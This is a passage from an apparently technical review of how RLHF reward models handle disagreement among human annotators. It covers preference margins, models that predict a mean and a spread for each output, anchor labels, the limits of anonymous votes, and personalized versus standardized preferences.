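A one-point gap between the two scores gives a loss of 0.31 on a pair with no margin and 0.69 on a pair with a margin of 1. The model therefore has to separate the scores further to reach the same loss when the votes are unanimous. The method strengthens agreed preferences but does not directly weaken disputed ones, because an evenly split pair keeps the ordinary loss and its single human label still pushes the scores apart.

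To test it, three annotators read 150 pairs from six datasets and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The largest gains were on datasets the model had not trained on, where the overall correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

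These gains are promising but uncertain, because the samples are small and the correlation fell on two of the six datasets. The annotators were also predicting a vote rather than casting their own. Ten answers from one language model reflect that model's uncertainty, which may differ from disagreement between people. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can represent a range of human preferences.

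Wang and colleagues instead use the average gap from their ten reward models as a margin. Their printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so this is presumably a misprint. They report that the margin improved performance, though only slightly on pairs whose preferences were already strong. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) takes its margins from judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. The model then has to give the stronger preference at least as large a score gap as the weaker one. This avoids asking anyone to put a number on the strength of a preference, but requires a new kind of label.

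### Predicting how much people disagree

A single score can represent disagreement only by moving closer to the score of the other output. That makes a pair of nearly identical responses look the same as a pair that half of readers love and half dislike. Some models therefore predict two numbers for each output, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s that represents how much people's opinions of it vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

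P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as σ in the Bradley–Terry model.

*Diverging Preferences* trained a model of this kind on all the votes, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. A difference in reward of less than 0.5 counted as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. On MultiPref, the model was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels (66%). It was better at identifying divisive pairs, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.46, where 0.50 is chance. On HelpSteer2, the scores were 0.58 and 0.48. The model still missed much of the disagreement in both datasets.

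With plain A-or-B choices, the means and standard deviations have no fixed scale. Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives A a 76% chance of winning. The result is the same if the means are 20 and 10 and the standard deviations are both 10. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number never changes a prediction, so pairwise choices can't determine how much opinions vary, however many are collected. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves the predictions unchanged.

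Fang and colleagues solve this problem with anchors, which are labels for single responses. Each response gets two yes/no labels that say whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one, much like sorting responses into bad, normal and good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the low and high thresholds, t₁ and t₂. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁

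For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of raters put a response above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If 98% put another response above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is about 1. Raters comparing the two responses would split evenly, even though their opinions of the first vary about twice as much.

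Anchors raised RewardBench accuracy by 7 points on MultiPref and 5 points on HelpSteer3 compared with the same model without them, but by only about 1 point or less on PPE-P. The anchor labels for these results came from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the other methods did not receive them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the judge rates quality rather than from a better estimate of human disagreement. A fairer test would also give the judge's scores to an ordinary reward model, or collect the anchors from people.

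It is also uncertain whether the predicted standard deviations measure differences in taste. Each response had one set of automatic anchor labels, with no record of how people's opinions of it varied. A response could get a high standard deviation just because the judge's score was hard for the model to predict.

### Why single votes cannot separate noise from taste

Even a perfect estimate of the vote share does not show why people disagree. Suppose 73% of labels favor A. Everyone may prefer A but make mistakes 27% of the time, or 73% of people may firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. If each label comes from a different, anonymous rater, the two cases produce the same data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for any finite number of comparisons. Anonymous choices can show which output people prefer overall, but not anything that depends on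 why they disagree.

A single label per pair does not show whether labelers would disagree about that pair. Using a reward model to estimate what share of them would prefer each response therefore requires assuming that similar pairs would receive similar votes.

Recording which rater made each choice provides some of the missing information, even with one label per pair. An analyst can then check whether each rater's dissenting votes follow a pattern, as they would if they reflected taste, or look random.

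Written reasons are less reliable evidence than they seem. Wu asked 50 people to compare chatbot responses and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. People can evidently give plausible reasons for a preference they never expressed. This does not mean that the participants' original choices were random, and the page did not let them compare the responses again.

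### Separate preferences or one stated standard

When the disagreement does reflect taste, a project can model different people's preferences separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for this approach. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the combined labels will favor directness, and the 40% will get answers they like less. Someone with unusual tastes in length, formality and technical detail will get answers that suit them less well in all three respects.

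Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's theorem, by which no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. She accepts that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models, because they learn numerical scores. She argues only that every way of combining preferences, including a plain average, favors someone.

The potential benefit of training a separate reward model for each user depends on how much of the disagreement is taste. If a 60 to 40 split comes from random mistakes, there are no individual preferences for separate models to learn. Each model also has much less data to train on. In 20 comparisons, a user who does not care about length has about a 6% chance of choosing the shorter response at least 14 times, which could easily look like a preference. Grouping similar users reduces this problem but makes the models less accurate for unusual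 users.

Gârbacea also discusses other risks of personalization. A system that knows someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate that person, reveal their private information or show them only views they already hold. It could also entrench people's current preferences by removing the friction that might lead them to change. She therefore proposes letting tone, length and format vary between users, while keeping factual accuracy and protection of third parties the same for everyone.

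The alternative is to write down one standard and train labelers to apply it, as the 2020 summarization project did. Other people can then examine and criticize the standard and check whether the model follows it. Gârbacea considers the objection that personalization would undermine this kind of accountability and replies that a model can keep shared core rules while adapting its style. This reply seems right for verbosity but is less helpful for refusals, where people disagree about what the core rules should be.

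An average of everyone's votes depends on who happened to do the labeling, and nobody has to defend it. A stated standard is someone's deliberate choice, but that person may have chosen badly, and the model still will not suit people who disagree with the standard.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest treating disagreement according to how subjective the task is. When labelers count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is an error to correct. When they must draw on their own beliefs, as in deciding whether a text is sexist, the range of answers is part of the result. Many tasks lie in between, and even a subjective task has some careless answers.

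Pushing too hard for agreement on a subjective task can make the labels useless. Kraus and Kroll recount a study that classified violence on television. Its detailed rules produced high agreement, but few viewers would have accepted the result, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A project can handle different causes of disagreement differently. It can correct labels where raters missed a factual error, let users choose between long and short answers, and state a rule for when the model should refuse. For an ambiguous request, it can train the model to ask what the user means.

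The project then needs an evaluation consistent with these choices. *Diverging Preferences* used a model of disagreement to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. In 21 of them, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favored complying. Responses that asked for clarification lost in five of six ambiguous cases. A model deliberately trained to refuse or to ask in such cases would therefore have scored lower for following its rule. The paper recommends leaving such prompts out of general comparisons, and a project can test them separately against its stated rule.
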